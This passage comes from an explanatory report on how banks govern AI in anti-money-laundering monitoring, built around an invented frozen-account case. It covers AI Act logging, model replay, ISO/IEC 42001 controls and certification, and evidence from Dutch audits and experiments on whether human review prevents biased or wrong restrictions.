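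Article 77 doesn't mention notices or challenges. Under the GDPR, the bank may keep personal data only as long as it needs it, so it has to justify a retention period for these fields itself. It makes sense to keep them as long as the assessment, because otherwise the log would retain the suspicion without the customer's answer.

The AI Act has its own rules on logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems:

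- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs with the documentation that this law requires.

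These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, according to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law. An amending regulation, numbered 2026/1744 according to Cooley (2026), settled the Commission's proposed postponement and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

Rahman's bank probably doesn't have to follow the logging articles for its monitoring model. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, AML systems don't ordinarily fall within Annex III. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the draft dates from 19 May 2026, has no formal timetable for adoption, and won't be binding even when final.

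Six months would be too short a retention period. The bank could delete its log of Rahman's freeze on 14 March 2028, perhaps before a court or ombudsman had asked for it. Article 12 also leaves most of the log's contents unspecified. It requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only if the system performs remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The bank would do better to apply the AML retention period to the whole log, whether or not the AI Act covers the system.

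### Replaying a decision after the model has changed

Suppose Rahman sues in 2029 over rent she couldn't pay. The bank now uses version 5.1 of the monitoring model, which gives her old payments a score of 0.62, below the threshold. This suggests that the model has improved, but to find out what happened in 2027, the bank has to run version 4.2 on the data it had at 09:12 on 14 September.

To replay the decision, the bank needs the old model file, the code that prepared the data, the threshold and the figures for the similar customers with whom the model compared her. Those figures may change daily. If the replay produces 0.87, the bank has probably saved everything it needs. A score of 0.79 would mean that something is missing and that the bank can't rely on the replay to explain why the software held her transfer.

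Article 77(2) lets a bank keep references to some records instead of copies if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A link to Rahman's current customer profile would fail that test because staff will update her income and address, so the log has to include the profile as it stood on the day.

The bank can't tell from the stored score whether Rahman's occupation led to the hold, but it could test this with a replay. It would change her occupation from self-employed to employed, leave everything else as it was and run version 4.2 again. If the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, her occupation would have made the difference between a hold and a normal payment. This would be strong evidence that the weakness recorded in the register affected her.

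The summariser is harder to replay because a language model can give different answers to the same request, and a vendor that hosts it may change or withdraw it. In its draft, the RBI asks firms to consider changes in behaviour caused by a provider's updates and to manage excessive variation in outputs. It also asks them to document AI models so that their results can be reproduced, but a bank may be unable to reproduce the results of a model it doesn't control.

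The bank should save the exact summary the analyst read, together with the instructions and documents the model received. It can then prove what influenced the analyst, even if it can never generate the same text again. Storage would cost little, because at two megabytes a case, all 10,890 flags at the larger invented bank would take up about 22 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

The bank must keep each model version's files and register entry for as long as any log refers to that version. If it retired version 4.2 in 2029 and followed India's ten-year rule, it could delete the register entry in 2039, six years before it had to delete Rahman's assessment.

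### What the logs can measure

Suppose a year of logs contains 2,000 automatic holds. Analysts release 1,500 of the payments and freeze the other 500 customers' accounts. The override rate, the share of the software's restrictions that people reverse, is 75%. Two hundred of the 500 customers challenge the freeze, and the bank lifts it for 80 of them, which is 40% of the challenges and 16% of the freezes. Neither figure shows how many of the 300 unchallenged freezes were wrong.

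To find out, the bank could re-examine a random sample of 50 of them. If ten of those freezes were wrong, the best estimate is 60 among the 300, which brings the total to 140, or 28% of all 500. With a sample this small, the true number among the 300 could easily be anywhere from 30 to 90. The reviewers must also ask the sampled customers for documents, because Rahman's payments would have looked just as suspicious in a second review of the original file alone.

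Review time needs to be measured in several ways. Rahman's alert waited 6 hours and 8 minutes for an analyst, who spent 11 minutes on it. The freeze lasted nearly eight days, almost six of them after she had sent the will. A bank that reported only the 11 minutes would look efficient, but it would leave out the long delay in reading her reply.

An average can hide the longest waits. If 95 customers wait one hour and five wait 20 days, the average is about 25 hours, which is not close to what any customer experienced. The bank should report the median, which is one hour here, together with the longest waits. The Nigerian standards come close to this by requiring systems to report the age and outcomes of cases, but they don't specifically require reporting of reversals after a challenge.

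The bank should also break the figures down by model version and customer type. If analysts release 90% of held payments from self-employed customers and 70% of those from employees, the model probably still flags self-employed customers too readily. The owner should then update the register and consider a different threshold.

The bank can use the same logs to test whether the summariser belongs in tier 1. It could withhold the summary in a randomly chosen tenth of cases for three months. If analysts freeze 25% of customers when they have a summary and 20% when they don't, the summaries are probably changing decisions. The bank can't tell from the freeze rates alone which decisions were right, so it would have to request documents from a sample of customers in both groups, including some whose payments the analysts released.

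## ISO/IEC 42001 compared with the regulators' requirements

The log of Nadia Rahman's frozen account needed fields from several countries' rules because no single regulator requires them all. A bank that operates in several countries would prefer one set of controls that satisfies every supervisor. ISO/IEC 42001, which the Nigerian standards name in clause 6(d), is an obvious candidate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). IEC (2023) describes it as the world's first management system standard for AI.

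India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in July 2024, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). The European standards body CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the UK and Türkiye, had to adopt it by September. Banks still do not have to follow the standard unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

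### What an organisation has to do

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems can adopt the standard. To conform, it must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example at Rahman's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out whom its AI affects and what they require, and set the scope | Decide whether the payment monitoring model is in scope |
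| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name the person who reports to top management on AI |
| 6 Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | Rate the danger of freezing an innocent customer's account |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Train the analysts who review alerts |
| 8 Operation | Apply the controls and repeat the assessments | Reassess the model before extending automatic holds from a day to a week |
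| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management | Check whether analysts follow the review procedure |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Look for other customers whose accounts analysts froze in the same way |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including those in local law. From July 2027, the EU's AML regulation will require meaningful human intervention in account closures, so a bank in the EU that conforms to the standard will have committed itself to that intervention.

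Clause 4.2 allows the bank to avoid this. The standard defines an interested party as anyone who can be affected by a decision, which includes Rahman. The bank must identify its relevant interested parties and their requirements, but it decides which of those requirements to address through the AI management system. It could leave disputes over frozen accounts to a separate department outside that system. The law would still apply to those disputes, but an auditor of the AI management system might never look at them.

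### How a bank chooses its controls

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, impact assessment and suppliers. The bank first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. It then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has not missed any, and it may add controls of its own.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a bank produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The bank may leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no outside rule requires it, but it can't leave out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. It must therefore assess the effects of its AI on individuals under clause 6.1.4. Event logs appear only in Annex A, so the bank could in theory argue that it doesn't need them. A bank with legal duties to keep records would struggle to make that argument.

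Control A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts of an AI system. It protects people whom the system affects, whether or not they use it. If the bank excludes the control for the monitoring model because "customers do not use this system", an auditor should challenge the exclusion, even though the stated reason is true. The bank would do better to include the control and explain that its ordinary complaints process meets it.

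Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice and contains much of the standard's material on human reviewers. ISO labels this annex "normative", a word it usually reserves for binding text, but organisations don't have to follow the guidance or justify departing from it.

### The controls that matter to a restricted customer

The controls on policy and roles require the bank to document its AI policy and allocate responsibilities. The guidance suggests that areas such as human oversight may need a named role. Staff must also have a way to report concerns about the bank's use of AI, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. An analyst who noticed that slanted case summaries were leading colleagues to freeze accounts could use this channel.

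Under the controls on resources, the bank documents the data, tools, computing systems and people its AI relies on. The guidance on data includes known or potential bias. If most of the training data came from salaried employees, Rahman's bank would naturally record that here.

Impact assessment is the part of the standard most useful to customers. The bank must assess how each system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, and must consider the results in its risk assessment. The guidance tells the bank to consider people's legal position and life opportunities, and suggests examining financial consequences. Under the guidance, possible effects on society include AI preventing access to financial services. Its examples are loans, grants, insurance and investments, but the concern applies equally to current accounts.

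The life-cycle controls cover design, validation, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs, but only for AI systems. A fixed rule that holds any transfer of more than half of a recent deposit may fall outside them, because the standard's introduction contrasts machine learning with "human-coded logic". A bank could therefore conform fully without examining the rule that stopped Rahman's payment.

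The controls on information provide more for the bank's staff than for its customers. Control A.8.2 requires the bank to give necessary information to "users", who are analysts in the case of a monitoring model. The guidance suggests including how and when to override the system. Rahman is what the standard elsewhere calls an AI subject, so she gets only a channel for reporting adverse impacts and whatever information the bank decides it is obliged to provide.

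The guidance on validation recommends methods for testing whether the people who make decisions from an AI system's output, or are subject to those decisions, can adequately interpret that output. This could help her more, and a bank could apply it by showing its restriction notices to a few customers and asking what they would do next. The test wouldn't breach the tipping-off rule, because it doesn't have to involve a real case.

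ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight in its controls on responsible use. The bank must document its processes and objectives for using AI responsibly, and must use each system as intended. The guidance recommends deciding at which stages to include "meaningful human oversight", which could include reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. It also suggests considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate.

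ISO/IEC 42001's controls on suppliers require the bank to allocate responsibilities and check that what it buys fits its own approach to AI. According to the guidance, if a supplier's system harms people in ways that conflict with this approach, the bank should require the supplier to correct it.

### How well the standard matches the rules

| Regulatory requirement | Nearest clause or control | Match | Why |
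|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of adverse decisions | A.9.2 and A.9.3, responsible use | Absent | Only the optional guidance mentions reviewers who can override the system |
| Model register | A.4.2 to A.4.6, resources; A.6.2.7, technical documentation | Partial | The bank documents its systems but needs no single list with owner, version and validation status |
| Risk tiers | Clause 6.1.2, risk assessment | Partial | The bank sets levels of risk, but these need not determine how strictly it tests a model |
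| Independent validation | A.6.2.4, validation; clause 9.2, internal audit | Partial | The validators may be the developers; the impartial audit covers the management system |
| Decision log | A.6.2.8, event logs | Partial | The system must keep logs while in use, but the control has no fields for the reviewer or the reasons |
| Explanation and challenge | A.8.3, external reporting; A.8.5, information for interested parties | Partial | Customers can report harm but have no right to reasons or a new decision |
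| Notification to the supervisor | A.6.2.7 and A.8.5 | Partial | The bank must work out what it owes the supervisor, but the standard creates no duty to notify |

The first row is marked "absent" because a bank could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with no human review of restrictions. It could document a process in which software freezes accounts and nobody looks at a case until the customer complains. If the bank had assessed the risk, its management had accepted the remaining risk and no law prohibited the process, an auditor would have few grounds to object.

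ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention a model register. Clark (2026), in *ISO 42001 for Financial Services*, proposes an AI system register that records each system's purpose, owner, risk tier and last validation date. The register is a good idea, but Clark wrongly attributes it to clause 8.1 and control A.6.1. Clark's mapping also cites clauses 8.5 to 8.7 and a fairness control numbered A.6.1.5, but clause 8 ends at 8.4 and there is no control A.6.1.5. A bank that copied the mapping into a submission to its regulator would be citing requirements that aren't in the standard.

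In practice, a bank can hardly assess its AI systems without listing them. But a note to clause 6.1.1 lets the bank assess them in groups, so it might treat "AML software" as one item and never separately assess the language model that summarises cases. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, explicitly recommends maintaining an inventory of AI tools. This is one of ten actions that its *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) recommends to central banks that use AI themselves.

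On risk tiers, ISO/IEC 42001 is better for customers than the American guidance. It requires the bank to assess the potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so the bank can't ignore Rahman's unpaid rent just because the bank loses nothing. But the standard doesn't link how often a bank validates a model to the model's risk, so the bank could still validate a high-risk model no more often than a low-risk one.

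The main difference on validation is that the Central Bank of Nigeria requires validators who are organisationally separate from the model, while control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets the team that built the model also test it. Clause 9.2 of the standard requires objective and impartial internal audits, but the auditors only have to check whether the bank follows its own procedures and the standard, not whether the model flags the right people.

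The bank also chooses the pass mark. Annex B gives the example of an organisation that measures a system by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

At the invented bank with 1,000,000 customers, the model has a precision of about 8.3% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 score is about 0.151. If the bank sets its F1 target at 0.15, the model passes even though it flags 9,990 innocent customers. The Nigerian standards share this weakness with ISO's approach, because they also let each bank define its own thresholds for false positives and false negatives.

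The guidance on event logs suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system processed and any outputs outside its intended range. Rahman's score of 0.87 was within that range, so a log built only from these examples could omit it. The log could also omit the analyst, the 11 minutes spent on the case, the grounds for the freeze and the will Rahman sent two days later.

### A stronger duty to correct mistakes

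Clause 10.2 could help wrongly restricted customers more than any control in the table. When the bank fails to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), it must correct the failure and deal with the consequences. It must also evaluate the causes and determine whether similar failures exist or could occur.

Suppose the bank's procedure requires analysts to ask a customer about a deposit before recording its source as unexplained. The analyst in Rahman's case broke that rule. The bank would have to search its logs for other freezes made on the same grounds without contacting the customer. If it found 60 among the year's 500 freezes, it would have to deal with those too, even if the customer never complained.

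The clause has this effect only if the bank has written such a rule, because a wrong freeze isn't automatically a nonconformity. If the procedure lets analysts freeze accounts without asking the customer anything, Rahman's analyst met every requirement and the bank has nothing to correct under clause 10.2.

### What a certificate shows

Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits. Accreditation means another organisation has checked the certifier's competence.

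A certificate's scope is the first thing to read. If Rahman's bank holds a certificate for "the development and operation of customer service chatbots", it has no bearing on her frozen account, even if it is genuine. Clause 4.3 requires a bank to consider its legal requirements when it sets the scope, so an auditor can ask why the AML models are missing. However, the clause doesn't list any systems that a bank must include.

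Two banks with the same certificate and scope may have chosen different controls, and only their statements of applicability show the difference. A bank must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which allows it to refuse most requests from customers. A supervisor or a large business client has a better chance of seeing them.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers. It adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of an audit to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), the British edition, explains that specific competence criteria are needed because this certification market is new. A bank certified before July 2025 should ask whether later surveillance audits have followed ISO/IEC 42006.

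To avoid conflicts of interest, a certifier may not advise its ISO 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It can point out opportunities for improvement during an audit, as long as it doesn't recommend specific solutions.

The certifier also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO 42001. ISO notes that it isn't product liability cover, so it doesn't guarantee that the bank's AI works.

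Auditors can't read every case file, so they examine samples. Suppose analysts at the invented bank skip a required check of the underlying payments in 2% of the 10,890 flagged cases, or about 218 of them. An auditor who reads 25 files at random has a 60% chance of finding no faulty ones (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). With 100 files, the chance falls to 13%. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against a widespread failure, but weak evidence against one that affects a few hundred people.

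A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the auditor checks each file against the bank's procedure. Suppose the procedure tells analysts to read the summary, look at both payments, check the customer profile and record their grounds. Rahman's analyst did all of this, so the file would pass even though the freeze was wrong. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to ask about the inheritance, which isn't part of an auditor's job.

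*CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. Deciding whether an organisation conforms to ISO 42001 is different from evaluating its AI system, and the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe. The paper's framework leaves the auditor's conclusion unchanged and adds a separate assessment of the system. Banks could do something similar by publishing, alongside a certificate, how many freezes they later lifted and how long customers waited.

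### Standards on impact assessment, logging and human oversight

ISO/IEC 42005 explains in more detail how to carry out the impact assessments that ISO 42001 requires. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it as a method for determining how an individual AI system affects people, society and the environment. Organisations can't be certified against it.

An assessment of the monitoring model at Rahman's bank might start with the weaknesses already in its register entry, such as its failure to recognise an inheritance. A customer affected by this failure would probably lose access to her money and miss her rent. The bank could ask about the deposit first, or hold only the outgoing transfer. The assessment could have protected Rahman only if the bank had turned the findings into instructions for analysts. Neither standard gives her a right to an assessment of her own case.

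The assessment also has to cover more than the monitoring model. If the bank assesses only that model, it may conclude that the harm is small because the model can impose only a 24-hour hold, but the week-long freeze came from an analyst who relied on another system's summary. Annex B recommends documenting the role of humans in relation to the system, which should lead the bank to follow an alert through to its effect on the customer.

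ISO 42001 leaves so much about logging and human oversight to the organisation that a bank will need a more detailed source. ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. European standards bodies have been drafting their own text on both subjects to support the AI Act. A bank should check which of these are final before designing a system around them.

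*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, gives an idea of what more precise requirements look like:

| Subject | ISO 42001 | Checks in ComplianceAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the log | For the organisation to decide | System, time, input reference, output, operator and risk flags |
| Model version | Not required in each entry | The log must link to version information so that others can reproduce the result |
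| Retention | According to the intended use, the organisation's policy and the law | At least six months |
| Human intervention | Reviewers who can override the system, as a suggestion | People must be able to disregard, override and reverse an output in time |

The distinction between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output is useful for banks. An analyst disregards an alert by taking no action on it, overrides the software by releasing a held payment, and reverses a decision by lifting a restriction that has already taken effect. A bank may let analysts disregard and override outputs but reserve the power to reverse decisions for a manager. In Rahman's case, the power to reverse the decision mattered most once her documents arrived.

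The checks still have gaps, because the list of log fields includes an operator but not the operator's reasons, and six months is far shorter than the AML retention period. A log that passed the checks would exceed the ISO 42001 minimum but still fall short of the log Rahman's bank kept.

### Is the standard worth adopting?

A bank with several regulators has good reasons to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because many of their rules require the same basic work. Each system must have an owner, and the bank must assess its risks, test it, monitor it and keep records. The bank can organise this work once and add local requirements where they differ. The US standards institute NIST has matched its AI risk management framework, clause by clause, to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the framework's item on regular monitoring and review of risk management corresponds to clauses 8.2 to 8.4.

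Many banks also have an information security management system already. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that an organisation with such a system can add one for AI with minimal effort, because the two share a structure. That is probably true of document control, internal audits and management reviews. But assessing how a frozen account affects a self-employed customer is new work, and an information security team may not have the right people for it.

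The standard may be even more useful in dealing with vendors. A small bank has little power to make a large software company explain its model. If many banks ask for the same documents under the same standard, the vendor has a reason to prepare them once. The Nigerian standards add to this pressure by requiring a bank to assess whether a vendor can give it access to audit and validation data.

A vendor's certificate covers the vendor's own management system, not the threshold the bank later chooses, the customers it applies the model to, or the analysts who read the alerts. A bank can buy a well-made model from a certified vendor and still set the threshold far too low.

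The strongest objection to the standard is that it can discourage banks from setting demanding procedures, because auditors measure a bank partly against its own rules. If a bank requires analysts to phone every customer before a freeze and they forget in 5% of cases, an auditor may record a nonconformity. A bank that has no such rule and never phones anyone may have a cleaner audit report, even though it treats customers far worse.

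The compulsory risk and impact assessments should limit this. An auditor can ask the second bank how it dealt with the risk of freezing innocent customers' accounts, and simply accepting such a serious harm would be hard to justify. But management may formally accept remaining risks, and the standard doesn't set a number of wrong freezes at which the bank must stop.

Certification also costs money that a bank could spend on reviewers, and there is little experience to show which is the better use. *LAAF* (2026) reports that evidence on adoption is still thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–25. Clark's consulting firm advertises a 100% first-time pass rate across more than 200 client engagements. The rate may reflect good preparation, but if almost every applicant passes, a certificate does little to distinguish careful banks from careless ones.

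ISO/IEC 42001 certification may add little for a bank that operates in one country and already has a sound model register. The bank can use the standard as a checklist, starting with the impact assessment and clause 10.2, without paying for an outside audit. Certification is easier to justify for an international group or a vendor, which has to convince many outsiders who can't inspect its systems.

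### Whether regulators accept a certificate

None of the regulators discussed so far accepts an ISO 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with its rules on customer decisions or models. The Central Bank of Nigeria comes closest, because a bank can use a certificate to show that it meets clause 6(d), though it can also show this in other ways.

The Central Bank of Nigeria assesses a bank on governance, configuration and effectiveness. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support the assessment of governance, but to show effectiveness the bank needs results, such as the quality of its detection and how it manages false positives. The Nigerian standards also require periodic review of a bank's AML system by internal audit and, "where appropriate", by external assurance providers. An ISO auditor could contribute to that review.

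Under India's June draft, a vendor's certificate also doesn't replace the bank's own validation. This is sensible because a test on the vendor's data can't show how the model will treat the bank's customers.

In the EU, the AML regulation doesn't exempt certified banks from providing human intervention or from letting customers challenge a decision. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Adoption by CEN isn't enough. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* notes that ISO/IEC 42001, 42005 and 42006 don't directly address the Act's specific requirements, and CEN adopted ISO 42001 without modifying it to do so. Most AML systems appear to fall outside the high-risk category anyway,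 so even a full presumption under the AI Act wouldn't answer Rahman's complaint about her account.

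## Evidence on whether human review prevents wrong restrictions

A decision log can show that an analyst spent 11 minutes on a case, and an ISO 42001 auditor can confirm that the bank's procedure allowed it, but neither can establish whether human review leaves customers better off. The Netherlands is a good place to start looking for evidence, because its banks employ many people to check customers and a public auditor has examined the results.

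### Many reviewers, few known results

The eight banks in the Netherlands Court of Audit's study had 13,000 full-time AML posts and put the cost of their AML work at about €1.6 billion in 2024, up from €1.16 billion in 2021. After inflation, the increase was 16.7%, according to the court's full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). All Dutch banks together filed nearly 250,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024.

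Even if those eight banks had filed all 530,000 reports, that would be only about 41 a year for each post. This suggests that a shortage of people isn't the main problem, although the staff also check new and existing customers.

The organisations that receive and supervise this work have far fewer staff. The Dutch financial intelligence unit has about 64 posts for analysing the reports, and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, has about 20 for supervising how banks carry out their AML duties. The intelligence unit doesn't assess the quality of the reports and gives banks little feedback, so a bank analyst can report customers for years without learning which reports were right.

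The court concluded that the Dutch approach is not effective or efficient enough, with many intrusive checks and little insight into what they achieve. It found no evaluation of the results, so its conclusion does not show that the checks fail.

### Three groups of customers

The court compared three groups that it expected AML checks to affect:

| Group | How the court asked them | What they said |
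|---|---|---|
| Hospitality businesses | Conversations with 149 owners | 70% had no experience of checks; most of the others only had to answer questions |
| Politically exposed persons | Questionnaire to 25 former politicians and 50 senior judges | More than 90% had been through checks; some banks blocked, closed or refused accounts |
| Religious institutions | Conversations with umbrella organisations | All had been through checks; mosques and migrant churches had more frequent and more intrusive ones than Catholic and Protestant churches |

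Restaurants and bars are a recognised laundering risk because they handle a lot of cash, yet most of their owners noticed no checks. The law requires extra checks on politicians and senior judges, which explains part of the contrast, but not why banks question mosques about domestic transfers with no apparent link to cash collections.

A restriction can follow from human contact that goes badly, as in one example the court invented from information it had received. A mosque sends money to its umbrella organisation for a fundraising campaign, and the bank writes to ask where the money came from. The volunteers on the board see the letter a week late, are shocked by its tone and miss the deadline. The bank blocks the account for a month, and board members pay the staff with their own money. The bank did ask before it acted, unlike the analyst in the case of Nadia Rahman, the translator with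 the inheritance.

The percentages don't measure how often banks restrict the wrong people. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the court expects that people with bad experiences were more inclined to do so and that launderers did not take part. The auditors themselves approached the hospitality owners, so self-selection affects that group less. Some of the gap between restaurant owners and judges may therefore come from the difference in recruitment.

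### Foreign-sounding surnames

The auditors also read a sample of 1,015 reports that the eight banks had filed in 2023. For 217 reports of suspected laundering, they noted whether the person had a foreign-sounding surname. About 134 did, or 61.8%.

For comparison, the Algemene Rekenkamer cites national statistics under which 16.2% of the population were born abroad, 5.3% have two parents who were, and 6.3% have one. Together that is 27.8%. If 27.8% of people also had foreign-sounding surnames, banks would be reporting them at about 4.2 times the rate of everyone else:

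(61.8 ÷ 27.8) ÷ (38.2 ÷ 72.2) ≈ 4.2

The comparison is rough because it measures surnames against birthplaces. Someone with a Dutch father and a Moroccan mother may have a Dutch surname, while the grandchild of immigrants may have a foreign-sounding one without being counted in the 27.8%. In a simple random sample of 217, chance could also move the result by six or seven points either way. These problems are probably too small to explain the 34-point gap.

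Legitimate reasons may explain some of the gap. Banks have to apply sanctions law and take account of FATF's list of high-risk countries, and migrant workers may be more likely to be victims of exploitation, which banks also report. The court couldn't establish whether such reasons explain the whole gap, so it refers to "indications" of discrimination. It also says it doesn't know what criteria the banks use.

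Banks investigate a customer before they file a report, so whatever caused the imbalance, that investigation didn't remove it. The audit can't show whether the investigators reduced it, left it alone or made it worse. Suppose a bank's systems flag 1,000 people and its analysts report 200 of them, 124 with foreign-sounding surnames:

| | Flags: foreign-sounding | Flags: other | Share reported: foreign-sounding | Share reported: other |
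|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems cause the imbalance | 620 | 380 | 20% | 20% |
| The analysts cause the imbalance | 500 | 500 | 24.8% | 15.2% |

Both banks file the same 200 reports, 62% of which concern people with foreign-sounding surnames. To tell the banks apart, an auditor needs the alerts that analysts closed, which never reach the intelligence unit. The court talked to five banks for background but did no research inside them. It also studied reports rather than restrictions, and had no comparison group of similar customers whose cases nobody had reviewed. A bank with complete decision logs could quickly draw up the table above from its own data.

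### What Dutch reviewers were trying to do

The intelligence unit's database is a state secret, so the court wrote fictional reports modelled on real ones. In one, a customer deposits €19,000 in cash and explains that it came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that cash gifts are normal at weddings in the customer's culture, but still reports the deposits because it can't rule out money laundering.

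That reviewer contacted the customer and got a plausible answer, but it didn't change the outcome. Hardly any explanation of a cash deposit can rule out laundering, so a reviewer who applies this test will uphold almost every flag. The test may be defensible for reporting, because Dutch law still requires reports of transactions that are merely unusual, but it is much too harsh for deciding whether someone keeps an account. In another invented report, a bank has closed the account of a woman who received €153 from relatives and then stopped answering questions. She had said the money was for a sister's operation in Iraq.

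Supervision encouraged this caution. The Netherlands Court of Audit describes how DNB put non-compliant banks through long remedial programmes with fixed deadlines, and how banks responded with rigorous checks regardless of risk. DNB acknowledges that it contributed to the banks' risk aversion.

The deadlines may also have affected the quality of the work. The auditors scored non-fraud reports from 1 to 6 on whether the bank had made clear who was involved, why it had looked at the transaction and why it was reporting it. Five larger banks averaged between 2.7 and 4.9. Banks sometimes filed large batches within a day or so, and there are signs that they timed these peaks to meet deadlines agreed with DNB. At one major bank, the average score fell considerably during such a peak, mainly because staff used standard texts that didn't explain the case. A standard text is poor evidence that anyone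 thought about the customer, although the report may still concern the right person.

DNB also found that banks' anti-discrimination policies dealt mostly with their own employees rather than their customers, and in 2025 it examined disproportionate checks. But the auditors saw only one DNB field investigation of a bank's AML compliance that explicitly covered the consequences for customers. Reviewers had strong reason to worry about missing a money launderer but little guidance on treating customers equally.

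Bunq, a Dutch online bank, took DNB to court over how far new data analysis technology can replace traditional checks, which *OK regulator?* calls a very unusual step for a bank, and won in 2022. The case put pressure on supervisors to accept such technology, though explaining how it reaches its results remained the main difficulty. The ruling gave bunq room to use data-driven checks, but it provides little evidence of how many innocent customers those checks stop. Bunq was also among the banks later fined for weak AML controls.

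### Professionals with a biased adviser

Experiments can separate the effect of the person from the effect of the software because the researchers decide who gets which advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

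First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a trust game, in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. Their "generic" models used gender and nationality, while their "fair" ones did not.

Each professional then looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic models that relying on them could lead to discrimination. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

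| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

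In the experiment, an adviser that people largely ignored still shifted their preference from women to men. A compliance officer who sees analysts disagree with the software in nearly half of all cases may therefore be wrong to conclude that it has little influence on them.

Participants also overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Privacy First warned that people believe the computer, especially when it confirms their prejudices. The evidence therefore supports the point about prejudices more than the general claim that people believe the computer.

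In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been correct, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part in the interviews, all volunteers, but an analyst at a Dutch bank would recognise their complaints.

Unlike AML analysts, participants had only a few facts and a grade for each applicant, and they could not consult a file or phone anyone. They also had to choose the better of two people, whereas an analyst has to decide whether one person's behaviour justifies a restriction. The experiment is therefore most informative about hurried review, in which someone glances at a score and a short profile.

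*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters on a real recruitment platform, gives a more favorable picture of human oversight. It scores shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores for fairer lists. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates whom recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand. The results also suggest that recommendations and manual searching worked better together than expected from either alone.

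One possible reason for the difference is that these recruiters could look for candidates outside the AI's list, while participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only pick A or B. If so, analysts who can open the payments and call the customer should do better than analysts who can only approve or reject. But the two studies also differ in their algorithms, measures and participants, so this is a guess that a bank would have to test.

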